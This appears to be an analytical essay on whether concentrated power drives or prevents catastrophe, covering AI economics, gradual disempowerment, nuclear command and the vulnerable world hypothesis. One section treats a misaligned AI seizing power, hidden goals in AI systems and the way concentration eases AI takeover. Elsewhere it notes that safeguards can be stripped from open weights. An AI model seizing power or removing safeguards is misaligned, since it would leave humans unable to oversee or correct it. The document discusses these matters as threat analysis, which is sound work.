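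Hadshar describes a more extreme possibility, in which one country or company outgrows the rest of the world combined. A country that started with a quarter of world output and grew by 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, would have 99 per cent of world output after about 25 years. It would have to keep its technology to itself for the whole period, and other countries would have strong reasons to copy the technology, or to tax or threaten the country that owned it. Carvalho doubts that growth would accelerate at all in his scenario. If people stopped learning skills because AI seemed certain to surpass them, productivity could fall.

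In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare an automated economy to a country with a lot of oil. They argue that resource-rich states can neglect their citizens because their revenue doesn't come from taxing people's work. Governments and companies that earned their money from AI would also lack an incentive to invest in ordinary people.

Suppose a government collects 100 in tax, 90 of it from workers, and could save 5 by closing schools. Closing them would eventually reduce what workers pay by a tenth. The government would lose 9 to save 5, so it has a selfish reason to keep the schools open. If workers paid only 20 of the 100, it would lose only 2 to save 5.

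Oil states provide mixed evidence for this theory. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. The usual counterexample is Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what good institutions achieved.

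If the resource curse is weaker in countries that were democracies before the wealth arrived, AI's version of it might be weaker in the United States, a long-established democracy and one of the leading AI countries. But AI could also be worse than oil, because the Gulf monarchies still need human soldiers, police and doctors, and a fully automated state would not.

Once AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply than people is widely available, Drago expects the outcome to be fixed within one to five years. The comparison with oil gives little support for such speed, because Norway has been a major oil producer for about half a century and Norwegians still vote governments out.

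### Disempowerment without a seizure

Kulveit and colleagues think people might hand power to AI systems bit by bit until no group of humans has much of it, whereas much of the writing on coups and monopolies assumes that some people will end up in charge. A company that checked every decision its AI made would be slower than its competitors, so it would have to stop checking or lose business. A ministry or an army with foreign rivals would be in a similar position.

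They distinguish mild from severe disempowerment. In the mild case, people might be richer than today, with less crime and better public services, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass and even what the existing law was. In the severe case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people would be unable to afford food even though the economy appeared to be booming.

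The main reason to fear that nobody would stop this is that losses in one area cause losses in others. Workers who lose their wages have less money for political campaigns, while companies that replace workers have more money to oppose laws that would slow them down. AI could also change culture as people come to depend on it for news, advice and company.

Whether such a process runs away depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose an initial change makes people lose 4 points of influence, and each point lost leads to a further loss of r points later. If r is 0.8, the total loss levels off at 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 points. If r is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left.

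Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People react to what they think is coming, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Workers who expect to lose their influence might organise, strike or vote for a ban while they still have it. In the example above, resistance that reduced r from 1.1 to 0.8 would make the loss limited instead of total.

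Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as AI gives states better surveillance and companies more money for lobbying. Strikes also lose power once employers no longer need the strikers, so people would have to object before most of the harm had occurred. Jedlička does not claim that conflict would end well. A violent struggle over AI could itself be a catastrophe, and it could come before AI systems were capable enough to cause one.

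Gradual disempowerment is hard to reconcile with the claim that concentrated power is the root of catastrophe. Most people would be unable to contest decisions, but the power they had lost might be spread across millions of competing AI systems. Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, this would count as concentrated power only if a small group controlled the systems. Defenders of Kemp's position could point to the competition that drives the process, but they would then be blaming competition more than concentrated power.

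### Harms that build up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a sudden event such as an attack by a superintelligent system destroys humanity or its prospects. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient, until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

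On this second route, a small disruption, such as a software fault or a false story, spreads through the connections between institutions. Other systems then amplify it, for example when one AI uses another's mistaken output. At some threshold, another small shock causes a large and rapid change. Power grids already fail this way when one station shuts down and overloads the rest. Kemp's account of the fall of Rome follows the same pattern.

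Bales calls his version a polycrisis, meaning several crises that make one another worse. It rests on three claims: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that together they will do much more damage than they would separately, and that the combined damage will be great enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. If H is the amount of harm, the second claim for two harms A and B is

H(A and B together) > H(A alone) + H(B alone).

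For example, a cyberattack on hospitals might cause 10 units of harm and a disinformation campaign 5. If the campaign made people distrust official advice and they ignored instructions during the attack, the two together might cause 25.

The harms reinforce one another mainly by reducing society's capacity to respond, as in a disempowerment spiral. For example, a government dealing with constant cyberattacks has less time for other problems. Inequality also gives the most influential people less reason to act, because they can pay for private hospitals and gated housing. Bales draws on Turchin's theory of unrest, so any weakness in that theory also weakens this part of the model.

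Bales aims to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help. AI might improve defences against cyberattacks more than it improves the attacks, or make governments more competent. A serious accident could also lead to regulation that prevents worse ones. Without estimates of these effects, the model can't show whether society's capacity would rise or fall overall.

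In his account, concentrated power is one of the early harms, as wealth flows to a few people and countries, and extreme concentration is one of three possible final outcomes. The other two are a general loss of human control and a takeover by AI. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society collapses. Concentrated power could help cause that collapse, but the collapse would probably break up large concentrations of power, as the fall of Rome did.

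### When an AI holds the power

Writers on AI takeover usually describe it as a technical failure, but it also resembles a coup. A small group could use superhuman AI it controls to seize power, or a misaligned AI could seize power for itself. If an AI system counts as an actor, a successful takeover would meet all three of Stead and Hobbs's conditions. On this view, loss of control over AI is the most extreme case of concentrated power, in which no human holds any of it.

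The comparison is useful because some safeguards work against both dangers. Auditors who look for hidden goals in an AI could find one that it developed by itself or one that an employee planted. Keeping people in charge of weapons makes it harder for a dictator or an AI to take over a country.

Concentrating power in a few people could also make a takeover by AI easier. Bales points out that an AI working for a very powerful person would start with a great deal of power and so need less ability to gain the rest. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* similarly pointed out that coup conspirators who used AI because they could not trust other people would have few people left to watch the AI.

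However, takeover by humans and takeover by AI need different remedies. Training an AI to do exactly what its operator wants would prevent it from seizing power for itself, but would make it more useful to an operator who wanted to seize power. Hadshar suggests that the fear of a misaligned AI turning on them might discourage some plotters. Solving alignment would remove that deterrent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accordingly lists the two kinds of takeover as separate challenges.

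A human dictator also needs a habitable planet and usually wants admirers, relatives or at least servants, while an AI ruler might have no use for any of these. Human extinction is therefore easier to imagine under an AI than under a human dictator, though Carvalho fears that human elites with enough robots might also see no reason to keep other people alive.

Dispersing power doesn't protect equally well against takeover by people and takeover by AI. Giving a hundred countries their own AI would make it harder for one government to rule the world, but it would do little to prevent an AI takeover if all hundred systems were copies of the same misaligned model.

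### How concentrated AI is now

The supply of computing power is already very concentrated. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated when the total is above 1,800. Nvidia's 83% share of chip sales alone contributes 6,889. The three large owners of computing capacity would together contribute about 1,480 if they split their two-thirds share equally. By this measure, ownership of the computers is much less concentrated than sales of the chips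 inside them.

These shares show who could acquire power more clearly than who has it. Nvidia sells chips to companies that compete with one another, and it can't easily take the chips back. Google also designs its own chips. TSMC would be harder to replace, but its factories are mostly in Taiwan, which China claims, so its position may increase rivalry between states more than it increases TSMC's own power.

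Recent evidence suggests that no single developer has a lasting lead in AI models yet. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the highest-scoring model on prominent tests at some point since 2024, and rivals have usually caught up within months. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone could download were on average about three months behind the best closed ones.

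A short delay could matter more if progress accelerated. If the ability of AI systems doubled every year, a developer three months ahead would have systems about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubled every month, its systems would be eight times as capable. Access to a model also doesn't guarantee the ability to use it on a large scale. A university can download an open model, but it can't run a million copies without the computers that a few companies own.

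The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War is more direct evidence about whether an AI company can refuse a government's demands. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged that decision in court. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" for how risks from concentrated power will appear in future.

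Anthropic was in a similar position to an official who refuses an order, which suggests that automation can move this check from employees to suppliers. The check is weak if the government can ruin a supplier that refuses, or choose another. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within days, although it said the agreement included similar limits. A government that owned its own models would not need any company's consent.

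People who worry about corporate power could draw the opposite lesson from the same events. Voters had elected the president but not Anthropic's directors, and a company that can decide how an army uses its weapons has considerable power. Accountability depends mainly on whether courts and legislatures set the limits, because they can restrain both the government and the company.

The wider economy is far less concentrated than the market for chips. Hadshar notes that no country produces more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. AI companies would have to grow enormously before they could ignore governments. Their present size is little evidence of whether they will grow that much, because the argument concerns systems much more capable than today's.

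### From concentration to catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow. A complete argument must explain how the powerful would come to do harm, and why elections, courts, competitors and other means of correction would fail to stop them. Similarly, they argue that people who let AI make decisions are not permanently disempowered as long as they can realistically take those decisions back.

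We can express this as a product of three probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(concentration) × P(serious harm, given concentration) × P(correction fails, given both).

If these three probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 1.5 per cent. The numbers are invented. Most of the disagreement is about the third probability. If concentrated power also disabled the means of correction, raising the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.6, the chance of catastrophe would be 9 per cent.

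The pathways differ in how well they explain that failure.

| Pathway | Why correction might fail | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Coup with AI forces | Strikes and uprisings would not stop an automated economy or army | Foreign states, or systems that refuse unlawful orders |
| Economic concentration | Governments would depend on a few companies for revenue | Taxes, competition law and public ownership |
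| Gradual disempowerment | Whoever stopped delegating to AI would fall behind | Common rules about which decisions people must make |
| Accumulating harms | Each harm would weaken the response to the others | Time to recover between shocks |

A coup is the most sudden of these routes to concentrated power, and the one where it is clearest why people could not reverse it. Voters can tax a rich company as long as they control the government, so the argument that economic concentration would be irreversible has to show how wealth would deprive them of that control. Rich people and companies influence elections today, but the side they back often loses.

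Stead and Hobbs avoid part of this problem by including entrenchment in their definition. If nobody can contest or reverse an arrangement, correction has already failed. Evidence that a few companies own most of the chips therefore supports only the first condition of their definition, and citing it as evidence of extreme concentration would be a mistake.

Permanence is even harder to show. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover within a limited period doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. If AI avoided the succession problem Caplan described, a very long tyranny would be more plausible than in the past. But automated systems would need repair, replacement and defence against rivals for centuries, and nobody knows how reliably they could preserve one set of aims.

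Concentrated power would not necessarily lead to serious harm. A secure ruler might have less reason to torture opponents, and could easily afford to make everyone rich. Hadshar mentions both possibilities but does not find them very reassuring, because the subjects would have no remedy if the ruler or a successor changed course. A separate argument is that central control might prevent other disasters, which matters most to people who think an AI race is likely to end badly.

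### Whether power would stay distributed

Hadshar also takes seriously the objection that power may stay distributed by default. AI might never become good enough at persuasion or research to give anyone an overwhelming advantage. If AI sped up its own development only slightly, competitors could keep up with the leader. Cheap access to good models could also help people who lack money or education more than those who already have advisers and lawyers.

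People who hold power now would resist losing it. Generals don't want a company to control the army, most rich people don't own AI companies, and politicians in democracies still need votes. Hadshar thinks almost everyone, including most powerful people, has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power. But each of the powerful might prefer to be the one who benefits, and secrecy or rapid change could stop them from recognising the danger in time.

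This objection is fairly strong against a forecast that one group will soon control the world, because several developers have similar capabilities, states have armies and courts, and the more extreme scenarios require abilities that AI may not acquire. It is a weaker reason to do nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best systems available to many parties. Such measures are easier to agree on before anyone knows who would lose from them.

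People could also lose power even if it remained spread among many companies and governments. If twenty AI developers were evenly matched, it would be difficult for any one of them to seize a state or charge monopoly prices. But developers would still compete to replace workers, and armies to replace soldiers. A person with no job, no shares and no place in the army might then have little influence.

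## Whether concentrated power can prevent catastrophe

Dispersing power among many AI developers would not stop them from racing, and it could put dangerous systems into more hands. Political thinkers have similarly argued for centuries that people suffer most when nobody is strong enough to stop them from harming one another, so concentrated power may prevent some catastrophes even if it causes others.

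### Hobbes and the common power

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote during his country's civil wars. He argued that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with others' help, so nobody is safe through strength alone. Even people who want only to keep what they have may do best to attack first. Without a "common power to keep them all in awe", nobody has much reason to farm, build or trade, because somebody else may take the results. Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to submit to a sovereign whom they could not lawfully remove.

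Long-run murder figures support part of this. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that western Europe had 20 or more murders per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages and about 1 by the mid-twentieth century. Governments became much better at enforcing the law over that period, although habits and living standards changed too.

This is evidence that people need someone to enforce the law, but not that they need a ruler whom nobody can remove. Hobbes thought that divided or conditional authority would lead back to war, because people would fight over who had the last word. John Locke objected in 1689 that an unchecked ruler would be more dangerous to people than they were to one another, as lions are more dangerous than polecats and foxes. Denmark and Japan have courts, elections and very low murder rates, so order doesn't require unchecked power.

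Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but he did not call for a world government. He thought this standoff was tolerable because kings protected their subjects' work at home. Nuclear weapons weaken that reasoning. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, warns that a large nuclear war might make humanity extinct, and no government could protect its subjects from that.

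### Peace under a dominant state

A single very powerful state might keep the peace without governing the world. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that a dominant state can impose order on the others, and that major wars tend to come when its lead shrinks and a rival challenges it. One possible reason, based on Fearon's bargaining model, is that two sides seldom disagree about who would win when one is far stronger. A dominant state can also give its allies less reason to arm. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to stop working towards nuclear weapons.

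The United States had no equal after the Soviet Union collapsed, yet Nuno Monteiro calculated in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that it had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. He argued that a state without rivals is freer to attack weak opponents, which then have more reason to want nuclear weapons. None of these wars approached the scale of a war between great powers, so a defender of Gilpin could accept them in exchange for avoiding a much worse one. A more serious problem is that Gilpin's theory predicts danger whenever the dominant state declines, and every dominant state so far has declined.

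Dominance has also been a poor way to control technology. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

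Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

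Bostrom defines devastation as at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* notes that most definitions of a global catastrophe would cover this.

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which Leo Szilard, the physicist who had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. In what Bostrom considers the optimistic version, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and searched homes after a few cities were destroyed.

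He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | Illustration | What might prevent devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can build a nuclear bomb | Policing that stops almost every attacker |
| 2a | Whichever state strikes first survives a nuclear war | An authority that can enforce agreements between states |
| 2b | Ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 to 20°C | An authority that can make every state cut emissions |
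| 0 | A physics experiment destroys the planet through an overlooked error | More caution, if the error can be found in time |

Only the first type comes from giving destructive power to small groups. In the second, the danger comes from states that are already powerful, which is close to Kemp's view. Bostrom and Kemp disagree mainly about the remedy. Bostrom looks for an authority above the states, while Kemp wants to reduce the power of those who create the danger.

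Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger every other country. Bostrom writes that one dominant superpower could, in theory, impose the necessary measures.

### Testing Bostrom's premises

The case for much stronger control depends on four claims: a black ball exists, people will keep inventing until they draw it, somebody would then use it, and no milder measure would stop them.

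Nobody can show that a black ball exists. Bostrom regards the question as open, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. Humanity was lucky that a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Small risks also add up. If every major invention had a one in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one black ball among 1,000 inventions. But the risk need not stay constant, because some inventions reduce the danger from others. A vaccine that laboratories could design and distribute within days would make many biological weapons less dangerous.

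People will keep developing technology in general, but they can avoid particular inventions. In 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life and might evade immune systems. Some of them had worked towards creating such organisms. Bostrom himself recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, though he expects this mostly to buy time.

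People are more likely to use a black ball if it is easy to use. Bostrom argues that in a large population some people will be willing to do almost anything, and he thinks more than one person in a million might destroy a city despite any threat of punishment. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide. The pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015, killing 149 other people, shows that such people can hold trusted jobs.

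Terrorist groups provide less support. FJehn cites a 2023 literature search by Kallenborn and Ackerman, who found no group with both the desire and the means to destroy humanity. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is a standard example of a group that wanted the world to end. But Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members and concluded that they expected to survive a nuclear war and help rebuild afterwards. These findings mostly concern weapons that are hard to make, so they don't rule out an attack by one person using a weapon that is easy to make.

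The most doubtful claim is that only intense policing would work. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, a thousand or a million, so he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is 0.3 of a tenfold step, because log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3. The risk therefore falls by 10 per cent (0.3 ÷ 3) if the possibilities cover three tenfold steps, and by 5 per cent if they cover six.

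By the same calculation, a police force that stopped 99 per cent of attackers would remove only a third of the risk over six steps. Bostrom therefore has good reason to ask for extreme reliability, but it is unclear whether any police force could achieve it.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to anything suspicious. If it cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. Mistakes would be a bigger problem than cost. If the system flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag some 800,000 innocent people, about a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expects the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people per plotter if a few major cities had already been destroyed.

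Experience with mass surveillance is much more limited but not encouraging. In 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

Governments would also have to build the system before they knew they needed it, because they might get only hours or days of warning. Bostrom acknowledges that keeping it on standby would create "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow alternatives. Stronger surveillance at home could also make war more likely, since the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh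 these dangers. His paper offers one reason for stronger control, and how strong that reason is depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

### Agents of Doom

In his 2021 article *Agents of Doom*, Kemp points to the few states and industries that already have the means to cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons are his clearest case. According to *World nuclear forces* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, nine states had about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026. They had deployed 4,012 of these with operational forces and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on missiles at high alert. FJehn adds that just 28 companies maintain and produce the American weapons.

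SIPRI estimates that Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the warheads in military stockpiles, according to Odessa Journal. FJehn's essay gives a figure of almost 90 per cent, but that is for all warheads. The two countries' share is falling because other countries' arsenals are growing. Control of nuclear weapons is therefore becoming slightly less concentrated, which few people find reassuring. Kristensen and Korda, who compiled SIPRI's figures, estimate that the stockpiles available for use hold about 130 more warheads than a year earlier, although the world total, which includes retired weapons, is still declining.

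FJehn suggests that one could easily consider the US military the largest contributor to global risk, because of its arsenal, emissions and new weapons. This leaves out the wars the military may prevent. If Gilpin is right, the same military could both reduce the chance of a large war and make one far more destructive.

Kemp also blames the character of these organisations. In a 2025 interview quoted in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he said the threats come from small groups "who bring out the worst in us", not from human nature. His book gives human psychology, including the desire for status, a larger role. If the book is right, removing today's dangerous groups would not be enough, because ambitious people would try to form new ones.

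How a government disperses power matters, as nuclear launch authority shows. The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. Bostrom cites evidence that during at least part of the Cold War, presidents also delegated this authority several levels down the chain of command. Delegation made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but it also gave more people the chance to start a war.

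Suppose that in a crisis each officer independently has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to launch. If one officer decides, the risk is 1 per cent. If any one of five can launch alone, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. If two must agree, it is 0.01², or 0.01 per cent. Sharing power among more people therefore reduces the danger when all of them must agree to act, but increases it when any one of them can act alone.

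Bostrom and other critics of dispersed power mostly worry about the first kind of dispersal, while Kemp wants more of the second. These positions are compatible, because a state could keep dangerous materials away from almost everyone while requiring several independent people to approve their use.

Real officials seldom judge independently, because they may see the same false radar signal or belong to the same faction. The Soviet Union had three briefcases for authorising a nuclear launch, and at one point during the attempted coup of August 1991 the plotters held all three.

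Vetoes can also block action that would prevent a catastrophe. If ten ministries each have a 90 per cent chance of approving an emergency vaccine programme, and all must agree, the programme has only about a 35 per cent chance of going ahead.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

The bioterrorism model mentioned earlier, from *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), helps show when many weak actors would be more dangerous than a few strong ones. In the model, an attacker's chance of completing each step of an attack rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so most actors have little and a few have an enormous amount.

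An illustration with invented numbers shows why the few powerful actors can still be the greater danger. If there are n attackers and each has a chance p at each of N steps, the expected number of successes is

n × p^N.

| Attackers | Chance at each step | Number of steps | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 weak | 10% | 10 | 0.0001 |
| 10 strong | 80% | 10 | 1.07 |
| 1,000,000 weak | 50% | 10 | 977 |

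If the weak attackers have a 10 per cent chance of success at each step, they add little to the danger. If technology raises that chance to 50 per cent, they become about 900 times as dangerous as the strong ones. They become more dangerous than the strong ones at about 25 per cent, when the task is still hard for them.

Removing steps has a similar effect. If weak attackers still have a 10 per cent chance at each step and the task takes six steps, they can expect 1 success and the strong attackers 2.6. With five steps, the weak can expect 10 and the strong about 3. A new tool that combined two steps into one could therefore give the weak attackers more expected successes than the strong.

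*Who Should We Fear More* also found that the hardest step largely determines who can succeed. Suppose the million weak attackers have a 50 per cent chance at each of nine steps but only a one in a million chance at the tenth. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 977 to about 0.002. Protecting one essential step, such as access to enriched uranium, can therefore prevent more attacks than watching everyone. This is a good answer to Bostrom where such a step exists, but there is no such step in making the glass-and-battery bomb he imagines.

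The model does not show who is more dangerous overall, because it covers actors who intend to cause harm, whereas Kemp's powerful actors mostly accept a risk of disaster while pursuing profit or security. A government can also deter another government more easily than it can deter someone who wants to die. If only one strong actor in a hundred would ever attack, the strong group's expected successes in the table would fall from 1.07 to 0.01.

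Kemp's answer therefore fits nuclear weapons today, because a small group cannot easily make the material for a bomb. Biological weapons may be becoming easier for small groups to make. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that most of the risk comes from people with few resources who would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the technology, and that AI could make biological weapons much more accessible. It recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, adding safeguards to AI systems and spending more on intelligence. These measures keep particular steps difficult without requiring everyone to wear a camera.

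### One AI project or many

Governments could apply the same reasoning to AI by restricting the most capable systems to a few developers, or even merging the developers into one project. A single project would have no domestic competitors to race, so it would have less reason to give up precautions. Thieves would also have fewer targets, and officials would have fewer systems to inspect.

A national project could still race against foreign ones. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded that merging Western projects would have an unclear effect on racing. The merged project might have a larger lead and so more time for safety, but it might also alarm China into speeding up. They were more confident that merging would concentrate power.

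Concentrating advanced AI in one project would also give people more reason to seize it. Suppose a plot to take over an AI project has a 20 per cent chance of success, and is worthwhile to the plotters only if their expected gain is more than 10. If the only advanced project is worth 100 to them, their expected gain is 20, so they have a reason to try. If there are five equal projects, each worth 20, their expected gain from seizing one is 4, so they do not. The difference would be smaller if a captured project could quickly outgrow the other four.

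Open access raises a different problem, because anyone can copy a model's published weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. But outside researchers can also use an open model to find faults and build defences. The danger therefore depends on whether the model helps attackers more than defenders, and whether it helps attackers with the step they find hardest.

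Open models may not disperse much power either, because people may need a lot of capital to profit from them, as Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) note in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Publishing a model could then give small groups a dangerous ability without changing who holds most economic and political influence. A developer could reduce this danger by publishing most models and restricting only those with specific dangerous abilities, but it would need tests that find those abilities before release.

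Putting a dangerous technology under international control so that no state owns it is an old idea. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work and punish violators, with no state able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted American disarmament first, and the plan failed. Each side would have had to trust the other during a period when the other could cheat, as in Fearon's commitment problem.

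A more modest arrangement worked better. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while five kept theirs. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. Treaties were only part of the reason, since many countries had American or Soviet protection or never wanted a bomb. The treaty is openly unequal, and the five have not disarmed.

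AI might be easier to control than uranium in one respect, because very few companies make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could count the chips in large data centres. But better methods could reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous system, and software is far easier to copy than a centrifuge. Rival governments would also have to agree on who ran a joint project and what happened to its results.

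### Strong institutions that others can check

Some political thinkers think a government can be strong without being unchecked. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty depends on a capable state and an organised society that keep each other in balance. Deudney made a related argument about international order in *Bounding Power* (2007). He described the early United States as a union meant to prevent war between its member states without putting one of them in command of the rest. The arrangement worked from 1789 until it failed in the Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 people.

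Strong, accountable states have a good record of preventing famine and murder at home. Their record is worse when the victims are foreigners or people not yet born, as with the bombing of cities and climate change. Accountability to voters therefore cannot fully protect against global catastrophe, and a world institution would need to answer to people in many countries, including people who live under dictators.

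Secrecy is another difficulty, since an institution that controls dangerous knowledge has to hide some of it. The court that oversaw the American programme for collecting phone records met in secret and kept approving the programme from 2006. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked the details. Oversight apparently did little until the public knew about the programme.

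Bostrom suggests a technical remedy, "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before a surveillance system operated, so any of them could block it, and officials would see only the information they needed. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. The parties would also have to stay independent for as long as the system existed. If a world government had a 1 per cent chance each decade of falling under the control of tyrants, the chance over a thousand years would be about 63 per cent, the same as for the black ball in the earlier example.

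Institutions with narrow powers are less dangerous. Bostrom notes that his argument supports only the power to prevent catastrophic acts that almost everyone opposes, not a general power to govern. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to this narrow kind of power. By July 2023, international inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared. The convention did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined, so a narrow institution may be safe to create but too weak to stop a determined government.

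### The proposed remedies

Checks on the authority to launch nuclear weapons have the clearest link to preventing a catastrophe. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that a US president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first should need the agreement of the secretary of defence and the attorney general. The rule would not delay retaliation because it covers only first use, though opponents say that extra approvals would weaken deterrence. The president also appoints both officials, so they may be less independent than the proposal requires. The evidence that such checks help consists of a few close calls. By one disputed account, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Nobody can estimate from such cases how much requiring extra approvals would reduce the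 risk.

Limits on wealth are harder to connect to catastrophe. Kemp has suggested a cap of $10 million per person. No country has tried anything like this, so the evidence comes from ordinary wealth taxes, whose effects on inequality and investment are not direct evidence about nuclear war or pandemics. Governments own all the nuclear weapons and many of the largest fossil fuel producers, and a cap on private wealth would leave them in place. It could have more effect on AI, where private investors and founders control several leading companies, although a state might then take over the work.

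Vincent and colleagues want writers, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies. Because anyone can copy information almost for free, its price tends towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever can gather and process it on the largest scale. Organisations representing many producers could demand payment, reports on how companies use the data or limits on what they build with it. The plan would need changes to competition law, and companies might avoid it by using data they already have or that their own models generate. The proposal is untested. It could reduce one source of concentrated power, but its effect on catastrophic risk would be indirect.

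Kemp also favours citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly prepared the way for a referendum that legalised abortion in 2018. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals in 2020, but the government rejected some and weakened many others. Assemblies can evidently reach detailed conclusions on difficult subjects, but they reduce risk only if a government acts on their advice. No assembly has yet had the power to stop a weapons programme or an AI system.

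In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp applied the same principle to research on existential risk. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had defined the subject according to its own values, and that the people who bear the risks should have a say in how societies assess and manage them. This is a strong argument about fairness, but whether democratic control would also make people safer is a separate, empirical question.

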